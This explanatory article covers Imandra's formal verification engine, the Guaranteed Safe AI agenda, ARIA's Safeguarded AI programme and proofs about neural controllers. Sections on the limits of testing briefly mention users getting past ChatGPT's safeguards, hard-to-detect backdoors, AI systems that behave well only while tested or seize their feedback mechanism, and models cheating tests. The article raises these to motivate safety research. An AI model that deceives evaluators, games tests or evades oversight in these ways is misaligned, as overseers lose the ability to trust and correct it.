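# Imandra and guaranteed-safe approaches to AI

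## What is Imandra, and what would make an AI system "guaranteed safe"?

Imandra is a company that sells automated reasoning software, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property or finds a case where it does not. Two college friends founded it in 2014 to check the rules of financial trading systems, and it now offers the same technique for use by AI assistants and people who write code with them. Guaranteed Safe AI is a research agenda that seventeen researchers set out in 2024. They want each AI system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings. Both the company and the agenda build on formal verification, which is decades older.

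### Testing and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property in every case the model allows. Software is usually checked by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the programmer expected. A program can pass ten thousand tests and still fail on the next input. A proof treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, so it covers all inputs at once, even if there are infinitely many. Imandra explains in an introduction for programmers that the developer writes down a property that must always hold, without having to think up concrete inputs and outputs.

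A tutorial by Imandra includes a small function, g, written in the programming language Python. It takes a whole number x and returns x multiplied by itself if x is below zero, or x unchanged otherwise. The comment above the function is a request to check that it "always returns a positive value".

A tester might try only −3, 5 and 100, and get back 9, 5 and 100. A proof considers each of the two branches. When x is below zero, the result is the product of two negative numbers, which is above zero. Otherwise, the result is x itself, which is at least zero. So g never returns a negative number. But it does not always return a positive number, meaning one above zero, because g(0) is 0. The input 0 is a counterexample, a specific case that disproves a general claim.

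Imandra nonetheless says that its engine, ImandraX, has confirmed the goal. This could be correct. If "positive" was translated from English into logic as "zero or more", ImandraX proved a true theorem that is slightly weaker than the one described in the comment. The difference doesn't matter in a tutorial, but in a real system, a mistake in the translation can remain even when the proof is flawless, since a person or a language model has to write the statement before any program can prove it.

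A theorem prover is a program that searches for such proofs. Because the search can be long and the prover complicated, it may be hard to trust the result. The usual solution is a proof certificate, a record of the finished proof that a small, trusted program can check without repeating the search. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the founding paper of that agenda, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so people don't need to understand the proof or the system that found it. According to Imandra's tutorial, ImandraX produces a proof object of this kind for properties that hold, and the object can be checked independently.

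### From dark pools to AI assistants

Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich founded Imandra. Passmore's doctorate at Edinburgh dealt with algorithms for nonlinear arithmetic, and Ignatovich ran a trading desk at Deutsche Bank, according to *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a case study on the website of the programming language OCaml. PYMNTS's *Startup Brings Mathematical Precision to Amazon's Gen AI* reports that Ignatovich constantly worried there that a developer might leave out a line of code and make the trading system break a regulation.

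In 2015, the company won a competition run by the bank UBS that had more than 600 entrants. The University of Edinburgh's *Grant Passmore, LFCS alumnus and AI innovator, goes from strength to strength* says the company won because Imandra found a flaw in the design of UBS's dark pool, a private trading venue that hides orders from the wider market. Neither the bank nor the US Securities and Exchange Commission had noticed the flaw.

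The flaw was in how the venue ranked orders. Any ranking has to be transitive, meaning that if order A beats order B, and B beats C, then A must beat C. Imandra turned the ranking rule, as UBS had described it in a regulatory filing, into a program and used its engine to try to prove that the rule was transitive. The engine instead found three orders and a state of the market for which it was not. Imandra points out that a sorting routine built on such a rule would still run, but its results would be effectively random. Because Imandra modeled the rule in the filing, the counterexample doesn't establish whether the bank's running code had the same fault.

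In 2017 Imandra modelled and verified an auction book for Goldman Sachs, and the bank put the verified models into production, where they check trades in real time. The OCaml case study also lists Citi, the US Navy and the American defence research agency DARPA as users. The case study is promotional, and Citi is also an investor. PYMNTS reports that Citi led Imandra's latest funding round, which brought the total raised to $23 million. Still, a bank's use of the models on live trades is better evidence than a pilot project would be.

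The company now has three main products for people who build with AI. Imandra (2025) announced ImandraX, the current version of its reasoning engine, in February of that year. A month later, Imandra (2025) launched CodeLogician, which uses a language model to translate ordinary source code into models that ImandraX can analyse. In June, Imandra (2025) opened Imandra Universe, which it markets as "Reasoning as a Service". This product lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pass logical problems to ImandraX and other reasoning engines.

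### How the engine works

Users write their models in IML, the Imandra Modeling Language, which is a pure subset of OCaml with added commands for reasoning. In a pure language, a function's result depends only on its inputs, and running it changes nothing else. A program with changing memory therefore becomes a function that takes the old state and returns the new one, and a loop becomes a function that calls itself. Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Imandra CodeLogician* that an IML model is both a program that runs and a piece of mathematical logic.

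For that to work, every function must provably finish. Otherwise, a user could define f(x) as f(x) + 1. This function would run forever, and its definition, read as an equation, would imply that 0 equals 1, a contradiction from which anything can be proved.

The user then writes a verification goal as a function that returns true or false, and asks Imandra whether it returns true for all inputs. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, in which the goal is that no list, when reversed, gives 5, 6, 7. After ten steps and 0.026 seconds, Imandra finds the counterexample 7, 6, 5.

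The difficulty is that the reversing function calls itself, so no formula of fixed size captures it. The search gets round this in stages:

1. The engine treats each call to the function as a blank, and rules out any answer that depends on a blank.
2. It passes the resulting formula to Z3, a widely used solver for logic and arithmetic.
3. If Z3 finds values that violate the goal, those values are a counterexample, and the search stops.
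4. If Z3 finds none, it also reports which blanks stood in the way. The engine picks one, writes out that call's definition one level deep, and returns to step 2.
5. If Z3 finds no violation and no blank stood in the way, the goal holds for every input.

This is called a bounded search because, by default, the engine stops after a fixed number of rounds. The choice in step 4 has to be fair, meaning that the engine eventually chooses every blank. This is the basis for the phrase "complete for counterexamples" on Imandra's product page, *Automated Reasoning Engine*. It means that if a counterexample exists, a search with no limit on its rounds will eventually find it, provided the solver can handle each formula along the way.

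That promise is modest on its own, because a program that tried every list in turn would also eventually find 7, 6, 5. Imandra adds speed and the ability to find deep counterexamples that blind enumeration would not reach in a lifetime. The promise also doesn't include a proof when no counterexample exists. A search that finds nothing after 25 rounds has shown only that no counterexample turns up within 25 rounds. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can always deliver either a counterexample or a proof for a language this expressive.

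Proving a claim about lists of every length usually takes induction, which shows that the claim holds for the empty list and that if it holds for one list, it also holds for a list with one more element. Passmore and colleagues use both bounded search and induction to check that reversing a list twice restores it. The bounded search verifies the claim up to 25 steps, and the inductive prover then proves it for lists of every length. The prover simplifies the claim with lemmas it already has, and builds a suitable induction from the earlier proof that the function finishes. When the automation gets stuck, the user can guide the proof by hand.

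The company's engineers almost always start with the bounded search, because models of real systems and claims about them tend to contain mistakes, and a counterexample exposes a mistake much faster than a failed proof does. They turn to induction once the search stops finding counterexamples.

ImandraX can also answer questions that are not yes-or-no. Region decomposition divides a program's possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the program behaves the same way throughout each one. Lin and colleagues use the example of a shop that gives premium customers a discount of 20 on orders above 100 and 10 on smaller ones, while standard customers get 10 and 0. The infinitely many possible orders fall into four regions, and ImandraX gives each region's defining conditions, the resulting discount and a sample order. According to Imandra's reference manual, regions typically do not overlap,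 and together they cover every input unless the user restricts the analysis to cases of interest.

The list is longer for a real system: ImandraX found 44 regions in the pricing logic for one segment of the Swiss stock exchange. Two neighbouring regions have conditions that differ by a single inequality, but the trade takes its price from a waiting sell order in one and from a reference price, such as the previous day's close, in the other.

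The sample points make good tests, one for each distinct behaviour, but they do not replace a proof. For example, the Python function g has two regions, x below zero and x at or above zero, and a test suite could sample the second region only at 7 and leave 0 untested.

### Why tests fall short for AI

The guarantees described so far concern what a program returns, but David Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI system brings about in the world. Dalrymple, the lead author, was then at ARIA, a British government research agency with a similar programme, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They criticise current practice, in which developers mostly test a model and have "red teams" try to provoke bad behaviour before release. Such work finds failures but cannot show that none remain. They recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT,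 yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A model can even contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

Tests can provide a numerical estimate of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this estimate is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a better than one in three chance of driving that far without one. The estimate also holds only while road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

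The argument depends on the assumption that deployment will resemble the test, and advanced AI weakens this assumption in several ways. Adversaries look for inputs that testers missed. Widespread use of powerful AI creates new situations. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, in which case more testing of the same kind adds little.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. Better steel and regular inspection presumably contributed to the decline too. The proponents would keep testing as one of the less demanding methods in a portfolio, but they doubt that it is enough for the most dangerous systems.

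### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system using three explicit components. The **world model** takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of what happens next and what the AI system will then observe. It may return a set of such forecasts when nobody can defend a single one. To handle people, they propose that the model list the ways a person might behave and that the guarantee hold for each. The **safety specification** assigns a score between 0 and 1 to the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) together with the world model. The **verifier** takes the same policy and world model and computes, bounds or estimates that score. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a range that society has agreed to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

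In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Imandra's work, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the new program behave like the old one and lack certain classes of security hole. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The language model can be opaque because the verifier may check the translated program instead of the model's inner workings.

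The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. Next is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, followed by an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. All of them are relative to the world model, so if the model is slightly unreliable, even a perfect proof gives a weaker guarantee the longer the system runs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a thousand steps and about 37% over ten thousand.

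The authors grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
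| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that keeps generating inputs to provoke failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees, they write, need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a tool explores the system's possible states and can tell at any moment how much it has left to cover. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero when there is a full proof. Level 10 adds human readability, though they consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a small program can check them.

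In 2024 they conceded that such guarantees imposed "a very high burden" even for simple properties of ordinary software, and hoped that AI would take over the specialist work. AI has begun to do so. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of those libraries. Nobody will read 180 million lines, so there is now a practical reason to use small trusted checkers. But security properties of a software library are among the easier things to specify, and automating proofs does not by itself provide a model of the world outside the computer.

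## How close is Imandra to the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda and ARIA's programme?

Imandra sells a verifier, one of the three components of Guaranteed Safe AI (GS AI), and a language in which customers can write the other two, a world model and a safety specification. It does not offer a general model of the world or an account of what counts as harm. Neither of its founders co-wrote the GS AI paper, which has seventeen authors, and its known ties to Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59m programme, are through a few researchers. Imandra and the programme have still moved closer since 2024, mostly because ARIA changed its plans and now funds work that resembles Imandra's.

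### What Imandra supplies, and what it leaves to the customer

A finished ImandraX proof would reach level 9 out of 10 on the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, and a bounded search that finds no counterexample would rank lower.

IML can describe physical systems as well as programs. Suppose an engineer models a 100-litre water tank whose controller checks the level once a minute. If the level is 80 litres or more, the controller opens a drain for the next minute, which removes 10 litres. Water flows in at no more than 5 litres a minute, and the tank starts out below 80 litres. The engineer wants a proof that it never overflows, and induction provides one:

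- If the level is below 80, the drain stays shut, and a minute later the level is below 85.
- If the level is from 80 up to 85, the drain removes 10 litres while at most 5 arrive, so a minute later the level is below 80.

The level therefore never reaches 85, let alone 100, however the inflow varies within its limit. ImandraX can find simple arguments like this automatically.

But the engineer chose both the limit on the inflow and the requirement, and a prover takes them as given. If a burst main delivers 30 litres a minute, the tank will overflow even with its drain wide open. The drained water might also run into a neighbour's cellar, which the requirement doesn't cover. GS AI depends on someone getting such assumptions and requirements right for systems much more complicated than a tank, and Imandra leaves that job to its customers.

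Another gap is probability, since the world model in GS AI returns the chances of various outcomes, whereas an IML function always returns the same result for the same inputs. An engineer can treat the inflow as an unknown and prove a claim about the worst case, as above, but proving that the tank overflows less than once in a million days requires additional tools for handling probability. Imandra's *Trustworthy AI*, an undated page about its research, describes a library in development that would help. Users would attach probabilities to a program's inputs, and the library would calculate the probabilities of its outputs. In the earlier shop example, if a tenth of orders come from premium customers spending over 100, then a tenth of orders get the discount of 20. The accuracy of that figure depends on the sales forecast behind it, so the library would still need a world model from somewhere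 else.

### Correctness, compliance and trustworthy AI

Imandra's home page carries the heading *AI reasoning where correctness matters most*, a fair summary of how the company sells itself. Imandra offers coding assistants a formal model of a whole project, which they can use to answer questions about the code, generate tests and check planned changes. It also stresses that regulated industries already rely on its techniques.

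Its customers fit that description. Imandra (2026) announced in June that BLOX Markets would use CodeLogician and another Imandra product to bring clients onto Openpool, a planned US share-trading venue for retail orders, and to check the venue's software. Imandra also has a defence research subsidiary that works with the US Navy, the US Air Force and DARPA, according to its *Automated reasoning for government, intelligence, and defense*.

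Imandra comes closest to AI safety in *Trustworthy AI*, where it names safety, explainability and fairness as concerns about machine learning. It proposes drawing training examples from every region of a system's behaviour, so that a learning algorithm can be trained on all the edge cases with less data. It also proposes checking whether a decision-making algorithm treats demographic groups fairly. Imandra reports verifying some simple models learned from real data, but calls scaling to larger ones an open research problem.

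These concerns are about whether a system performs as required. Dalrymple and colleagues share them, but also worry that an AI system trained on human feedback might take control of the feedback mechanism instead of doing what people want, and that future systems might threaten humanity's existence. Imandra does not discuss catastrophic risk on its home page or in *Trustworthy AI*. Companies rarely discuss such risks on product pages, so the omission does not show what its founders believe.

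### ARIA's programme, from gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA published its original plan in early 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director, and work began mid-year. The plan centred on a gatekeeper, which ARIA described in a call for proposals as AI built to find and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. An AI system might help balance a power grid or plan a clinical trial, but it could act only through outputs that the gatekeeper had verified against a specification. The larger aim was political, as successful demonstrations were supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers, Ammann (2026) recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis.

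ARIA's plan had three strands. One would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another would develop the machine learning needed to use those tools, and the last would apply the results in industry. For the machine-learning strand, ARIA offered a single £18m grant, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a non-profit organisation. ARIA asked for high standards of governance and security, and paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals before the deadline of 1 October 2025.

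ARIA cancelled the strand within two months of that deadline. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought commercial AI would soon gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He told colleagues he probably wouldn't pick any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well so far, given the 180 million lines of proofs that Claude wrote in 2026.

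ARIA also dropped its planned second round of industrial applications, for a more fundamental reason. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the plan assumed high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that this proved wrong. The plan was to show that access through a gatekeeper is much safer than access through a general-purpose chat service. That comparison matters less once anyone can use the chat service, because a malicious user will use it instead of the gatekeeper.

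Nora Ammann, an author of the GS AI paper who had helped run the programme since before its launch, then succeeded Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann judges that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient to AI. ARIA has put the £18m from the cancelled machine-learning strand into the tools.

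These tools are more ambitious than Imandra's in several respects. ARIA wants a common mathematical language that can describe software, physical processes, chance events and neural networks together. A specification in that language could cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. ARIA is also designing a proof store that large numbers of AI agents could work on in parallel, and that would accept a theorem only if its proof passed a check. It funds research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable, which Imandra's products do not address.

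Dalrymple wants AI companies to train their models with the toolkit, so ARIA plans to release it as open source. Models trained to write code that passes tests sometimes learn to cheat the tests. Dalrymple thinks a proof checker is harder to cheat because a proof has to cover every case. That seems right, though a model could still exploit a badly written specification, just as a prover can confirm that g is "positive" in a sense that includes zero.

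The demonstrations have moved to cybersecurity. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. An attack that only sends data to a computer works by making the code do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the code does only what its specification allows, such an attacker has nothing to exploit. ARIA's favourite precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme whose verified software withstood determined attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

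Cybersecurity also makes the world model much easier to write, since it has to describe processors and network traffic instead of a whole society. But the argument excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and data leaks through physical signals such as a chip's power use. ARIA cites estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success against them would not prevent most of the cost.

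The call offered £20m for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one "red team", which attacks it. They work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. The blue teams build and verify a component for six weeks.
2. The red team, which has been able to watch the whole process, spends a week trying to break it.
3. The blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target.

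ARIA included the red team because a proof doesn't cover anything its specification left out. ARIA has since gone beyond its original offer by backing eight projects with £22m. It says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Containing an agent is still close to the original gatekeeper idea. Most of the other work now protects the software around AI systems or checks the software those systems write. Imandra has a commercial product for checking AI-written software.

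### People and money

ARIA's list of theory projects has 22 entries, and Imandra is not among them. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead one active project, on a logic for verified machine learning. Komendantskaya has written papers on neural network verification with Grant Passmore, Imandra's co-founder, but the acknowledgments in their 2026 paper do not name ARIA. Imandra's staff page also lists Remi Desmartin as a research fellow and a doctoral student at Heriot-Watt University, one of Komendantskaya's two institutions. People in both places therefore work on the same problem, sometimes together, but these links are not evidence that ARIA funds Imandra or uses its software.

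The theory list covers only part of the programme, so Imandra could still have a role elsewhere in it. ARIA's programme page describes the subjects of the eight cybersecurity projects but doesn't name the teams. ARIA accepts new proposals for blue teams on a rolling basis, so more may join.

Imandra's known investors are conventional. Besides Citi, they include AlbionVC, IQ Capital and LiveOak Venture Partners, which led a $5 million seed round, according to the University of Edinburgh. IQ Capital's page on Imandra now lists its investment as "exited". DARPA works with Imandra's subsidiary, and Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the HACMS programme at DARPA. This overlap is not surprising, because DARPA has funded a great deal of formal verification.

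### How Imandra compares with similar efforts

Galois, an American formal methods firm, is building a benchmark called *Metron* with funding from ARIA. It will measure how well AI models can prove things about realistic software, including the interactions with operating systems that simpler tests leave out. Experts write new problems and keep them private so that they don't leak into training data. Imandra also has a benchmark, on which it reports that CodeLogician raises language models' accuracy by 41 to 47 percentage points. Imandra derived the correct answers from its own region decomposition, so the benchmark favours the questions its software is designed to answer.

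To use Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a customer such as an airline uploads its refund policy, a language model turns the policy into logical rules, and the customer reviews them. The service then checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from the rules, but not whether the policy is a good one. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, says Amazon funds it because customers ask for it. Cook adds that this was not true at previous employers.

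The closest competitor to CodeLogician may be Harmonic's *Aristotle*. It translates C code into Lean, a language for writing proofs, and then searches for a proof that Lean can check. In Harmonic's example, the property to be proved is that a server's response is never longer than the request. A programmer can write the property formally, or describe it in English and let AI write the theorem. A conventional compiler translates the code, so the same code always produces the same translation. CodeLogician uses a language model to translate code, so its users also need to look for mistakes in the translation.

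| Effort | What does it verify? | Who writes the specification? | Who pays? | Are the tools open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imandra | Models of programs and other systems | The user or an AI assistant | Investors, financial and defence customers, and subscribers at $25 to $799 a month | No, Imandra sells access to its engine |
| Galois's Metron | AI models' ability to prove properties of software | Experts who write the test problems | ARIA | Yes, but the test problems are private |
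| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | Chatbot answers | The customer, with help from a language model | Amazon and its customers | No, it is a cloud service |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Software and chip designs | The user, or AI working from plain English | Investors and customers | No, but the Lean checker is open source |

An outsider can check a proof certificate without access to the prover, which makes a closed prover less of a problem for GS AI. But the outsider also needs to read the model and the specification, and a bank may not want to publish either.

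Some people who worry about catastrophic risk now invest in companies much like Imandra. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long funded research on existential risk. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* that his fund Metaplanet joined a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London start-up whose AI searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-wrote the GS AI paper, co-founded &Truth in early 2026 to prove code safe with the help of AI. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, the company has raised $70 million, which is not far short of the budget for ARIA's entire programme.

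## How can a reasoning engine give guarantees about a system with a neural part?

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can show that the network is safe just by reading them. Engineers can still get guarantees by putting conventional software around the network. This reasoning wrapper either checks the network's outputs before anything acts on them, or proves a property of the whole system from a simpler property of the network. Imandra's engine was used in a proof about a car with a neural controller, and CodeLogician also uses it. The car proof covers the network itself, while a CodeLogician proof covers a program but not the language model that helped to analyse it.

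### Why a wrapper can help

Wrappers, like proof certificates, rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess. Wrong answers from an unreliable source waste time, but the check rejects them.

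The trusted part of a system can therefore stay small while the untrusted part grows. A company could replace its language model without weakening the guarantee, as long as it kept the same checker.

However, the check guarantees only the properties it tests. Multiplying 83 by 97 does not show that either number is prime. A wrapper that rejects every answer is safe but useless, so the untrusted part still has to produce enough answers that pass the check.

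A controller adds another difficulty because it makes decisions continually, and decisions that each look reasonable can together steer a car off the road. A guarantee therefore requires a proof that if every decision passes the check, the car will stay safe for as long as it drives.

### A neural controller in a crosswind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for a simulated car. Grant Passmore of Imandra is a co-author. The car drives along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways, and a noisy sensor measures its distance from the centre line. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road. The problem dates from 1990, when Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore verified a car with a conventional controller. In the new version,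 a neural network steers the car.

One approach is to write the whole network as a program in the prover's own language. Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues did this in Imandra in *CheckINN* (2022). They proved general facts about some kinds of network, such as when raising an input can never lower the output. They also checked particular networks, including some from ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance. But one of their methods handled only whole numbers and small networks, and Imandra could not match the performance of specialised verifiers on ACAS Xu.

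Daggitt and colleagues now consider it impractical to represent realistic networks inside a prover. PyTorch, a common tool for building networks, has about 3,500 kinds of operation, and earlier attempts to represent networks in provers supported three. Other tools can analyse a network and its surroundings together, but usually for a few hundred steps at most.

The 2026 proof avoids both problems by splitting the work into two claims:

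1. The network N has a certain property, ψ (psi).
2. Any controller that has ψ keeps the car on the road.

In symbols, this is ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))). Here f is any controller, S is the conventional software around it, W is the world model and Φ is the safety specification. A specialised solver proves that the network N has property ψ, and a theorem prover such as Imandra proves the claim about all controllers without needing to analyse the network's internals.

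The world model is simple. At each step:

- The wind speed changes by at most 1.
- The car's position changes by its velocity plus the new wind speed.
- The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
- The controller takes the current and previous readings and chooses a change in velocity.

The figures fit a road that extends 3 units on either side of its centre line. While the car is on the road, its readings therefore lie between −3.25 and 3.25. For every pair of readings in that range, ψ requires that

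|N(current, previous) + 2 × current − previous| < 1.25.

The expression 2 × current − previous gives the position the car would reach if it moved as far in the next step as in the last one. The network has to cancel most of this value. For example, if the readings are 0.5 and then 1, the car seems to be heading for 1.5, so the network must change the velocity by −1.5, give or take 1.25.

To see why ψ is enough, let d be the sum of the car's position, its velocity and the wind speed. This is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't change. Suppose the car is on the road now and |d| < 2.

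- The wind shifts by at most 1 before the car moves, so the car's next position is less than 3 from the centre line. It is still on the road.
- Both readings are then within 3.25 of zero, so ψ applies. The old velocity plus the new wind speed is exactly the distance the car has just moved, so the new value of d is 2 × (new position) − (old position) + N.
- If the readings were exact, ψ would keep this below 1.25. The sensor error counts twice for the new reading and once for the old one, which adds at most 0.75. The new d is therefore less than 2 in size again.

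A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, has a d of 0. By induction, it stays on the road at every later step.

This argument holds for any controller that satisfies ψ, so engineers could replace the network with another that satisfies ψ without redoing the argument. They could also leave the network unverified and add a few lines of code that check each output as the car drives. If an output violated ψ, the code would replace it with previous − 2 × current, which always satisfies ψ. The car would be just as safe under the same assumptions, but the network would be of little use if its outputs needed constant correction.

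### What Imandra takes on trust

In the car example, a neural network verifier called Marabou checks the network. It searches for a pair of readings in the allowed range that makes the network violate ψ. Most units in such a network compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace any negative result with zero, which makes the network hard to analyse as a whole. But once Marabou assumes that a unit's sum is negative, or that it isn't, that unit follows a linear equation. Marabou splits the problem into as many of these cases as it needs and solves the equations in each. If no case has a solution, the network satisfies ψ.

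An engineer writes ψ once, in a language called Vehicle. The Vehicle compiler translates ψ into a training objective for the network, a set of queries for Marabou and a file for the theorem prover. This makes it less likely that Marabou will prove one property while the prover assumes another. In the only earlier work of this kind that Daggitt and colleagues know of, researchers had to join the two proofs by hand, on paper.

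In the file for Imandra, the controller is a function whose contents are hidden. Imandra accepts ψ as an axiom, without proof, and proves that the car stays on the road if ψ is true. Daggitt and colleagues obtained the same result in three other provers, Agda, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, so the method does not depend on Imandra. They did a harder proof, about a device that doses an antibiotic, in Rocq, which has richer calculus libraries.

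The axiom is reliable only if Marabou and Vehicle's compiler are correct and the car runs the same network that Marabou checked. With Agda, Vehicle keeps a fingerprint of the network file, which reveals any later change. The Imandra version has no such check, so engineers who retrain the network have to remember to verify it again.

Marabou is the bigger worry, because it is a large program that does its arithmetic with rounded numbers. Researchers have shown that bugs and rounding errors can make network verifiers give wrong answers, and that an attacker can exploit this. Proving Marabou correct would be close to infeasible. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a much simpler program, written in Imandra, for checking each of Marabou's results.

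For example, suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, a hidden unit computes h = 2x, the output is y = 3h, and any y of 7 or more is unsafe. The equations are h − 2x = 0 and y − 3h = 0. Marabou supplies the multipliers 3 and 1 as evidence. The checker multiplies the first equation by 3, adds the second, and gets y − 6x = 0. But if y is at least 7 and x is at most 1, then y − 6x is at least 1. This contradicts the equation, so no allowed input gives an unsafe output.

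The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution. Using them takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them took a long search. For a whole network, the proof certificate is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case.

The 2024 version proved only the core of the checker correct. The later, published version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, proved the whole algorithm sound, which means that if the checker accepts a certificate, no input gives the unsafe output. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot affect its result. It works for networks whose units either replace negative sums with zero or leave their sums unchanged.

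On average, the Imandra program takes about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou takes to verify a network and check its own proof. In exchange, users get a result that depends on a small, proved program instead of a large, unproved one. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues also note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that the certificates tend to be extremely large, which limits their use.

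This checker is also the most direct known link between Imandra and ARIA's programme. An ARIA "Safeguarded AI" grant partly supported Ekaterina Komendantskaya's work on it, and Imandra sponsored Remi Desmartin's doctorate. The research uses Imandra's software, but the ARIA grant supported a university researcher and not the company.

Nobody has yet connected the checker to the car proof. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import Marabou's proofs into Imandra along with fuller descriptions of the networks. Imandra could then prove ψ as a theorem instead of assuming it, leaving the limits on the wind and the sensor error as the main assumptions.

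### A language model that prepares the proof

In the car, the network is part of the system that has to be safe. CodeLogician uses a language model only to analyse a program, and the language model need not be present when that program later runs. Lin and colleagues describe a process with five main steps:

1. CodeLogician reads a Python file and works out its types, its control flow and the other files it depends on. It deals with those other files first.
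2. A language model rewrites the file in IML. If the code calls an outside library, the model can include that call as a function with hidden contents, like the car's controller. It can also replace the call with an approximation.
3. ImandraX checks that the IML model has consistent types, that no definitions are missing and that every function finishes. If ImandraX rejects it, the language model tries again, and it can ask the user for help.
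4. The user or the language model writes a query. This can be a property to prove or a request for region decomposition.
5. ImandraX returns a proof, a counterexample or a list of regions. The language model explains the result, and a separate tool can turn the sample points into Python tests.

Lin and colleagues contrast CodeLogician with systems in which a prover only accepts or rejects what a language model writes. CodeLogician's users can also ask where a program's behaviour changes and under what conditions.

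One case study is about auctions on the London Stock Exchange. Such an auction collects orders for a while and then matches them all at once, in an event called the uncross. If an order is due to expire while orders are being collected, the exchange keeps it active until after the uncross. Lin and colleagues asked ImandraX to prove that an uncross and an expiry can never happen at the same moment.

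ImandraX found a counterexample. The uncross and the order's expiry are both due at time 2700. The program protects the order by moving its expiry to 2701, just after the scheduled uncross. But another feature, which can extend the auction, delays the uncross to 2701 as well. Each feature works correctly on its own, and testers could easily miss the combination. Imandra had extended the exchange's specification for this example, so the bug is not evidence of a fault in the exchange's own software.

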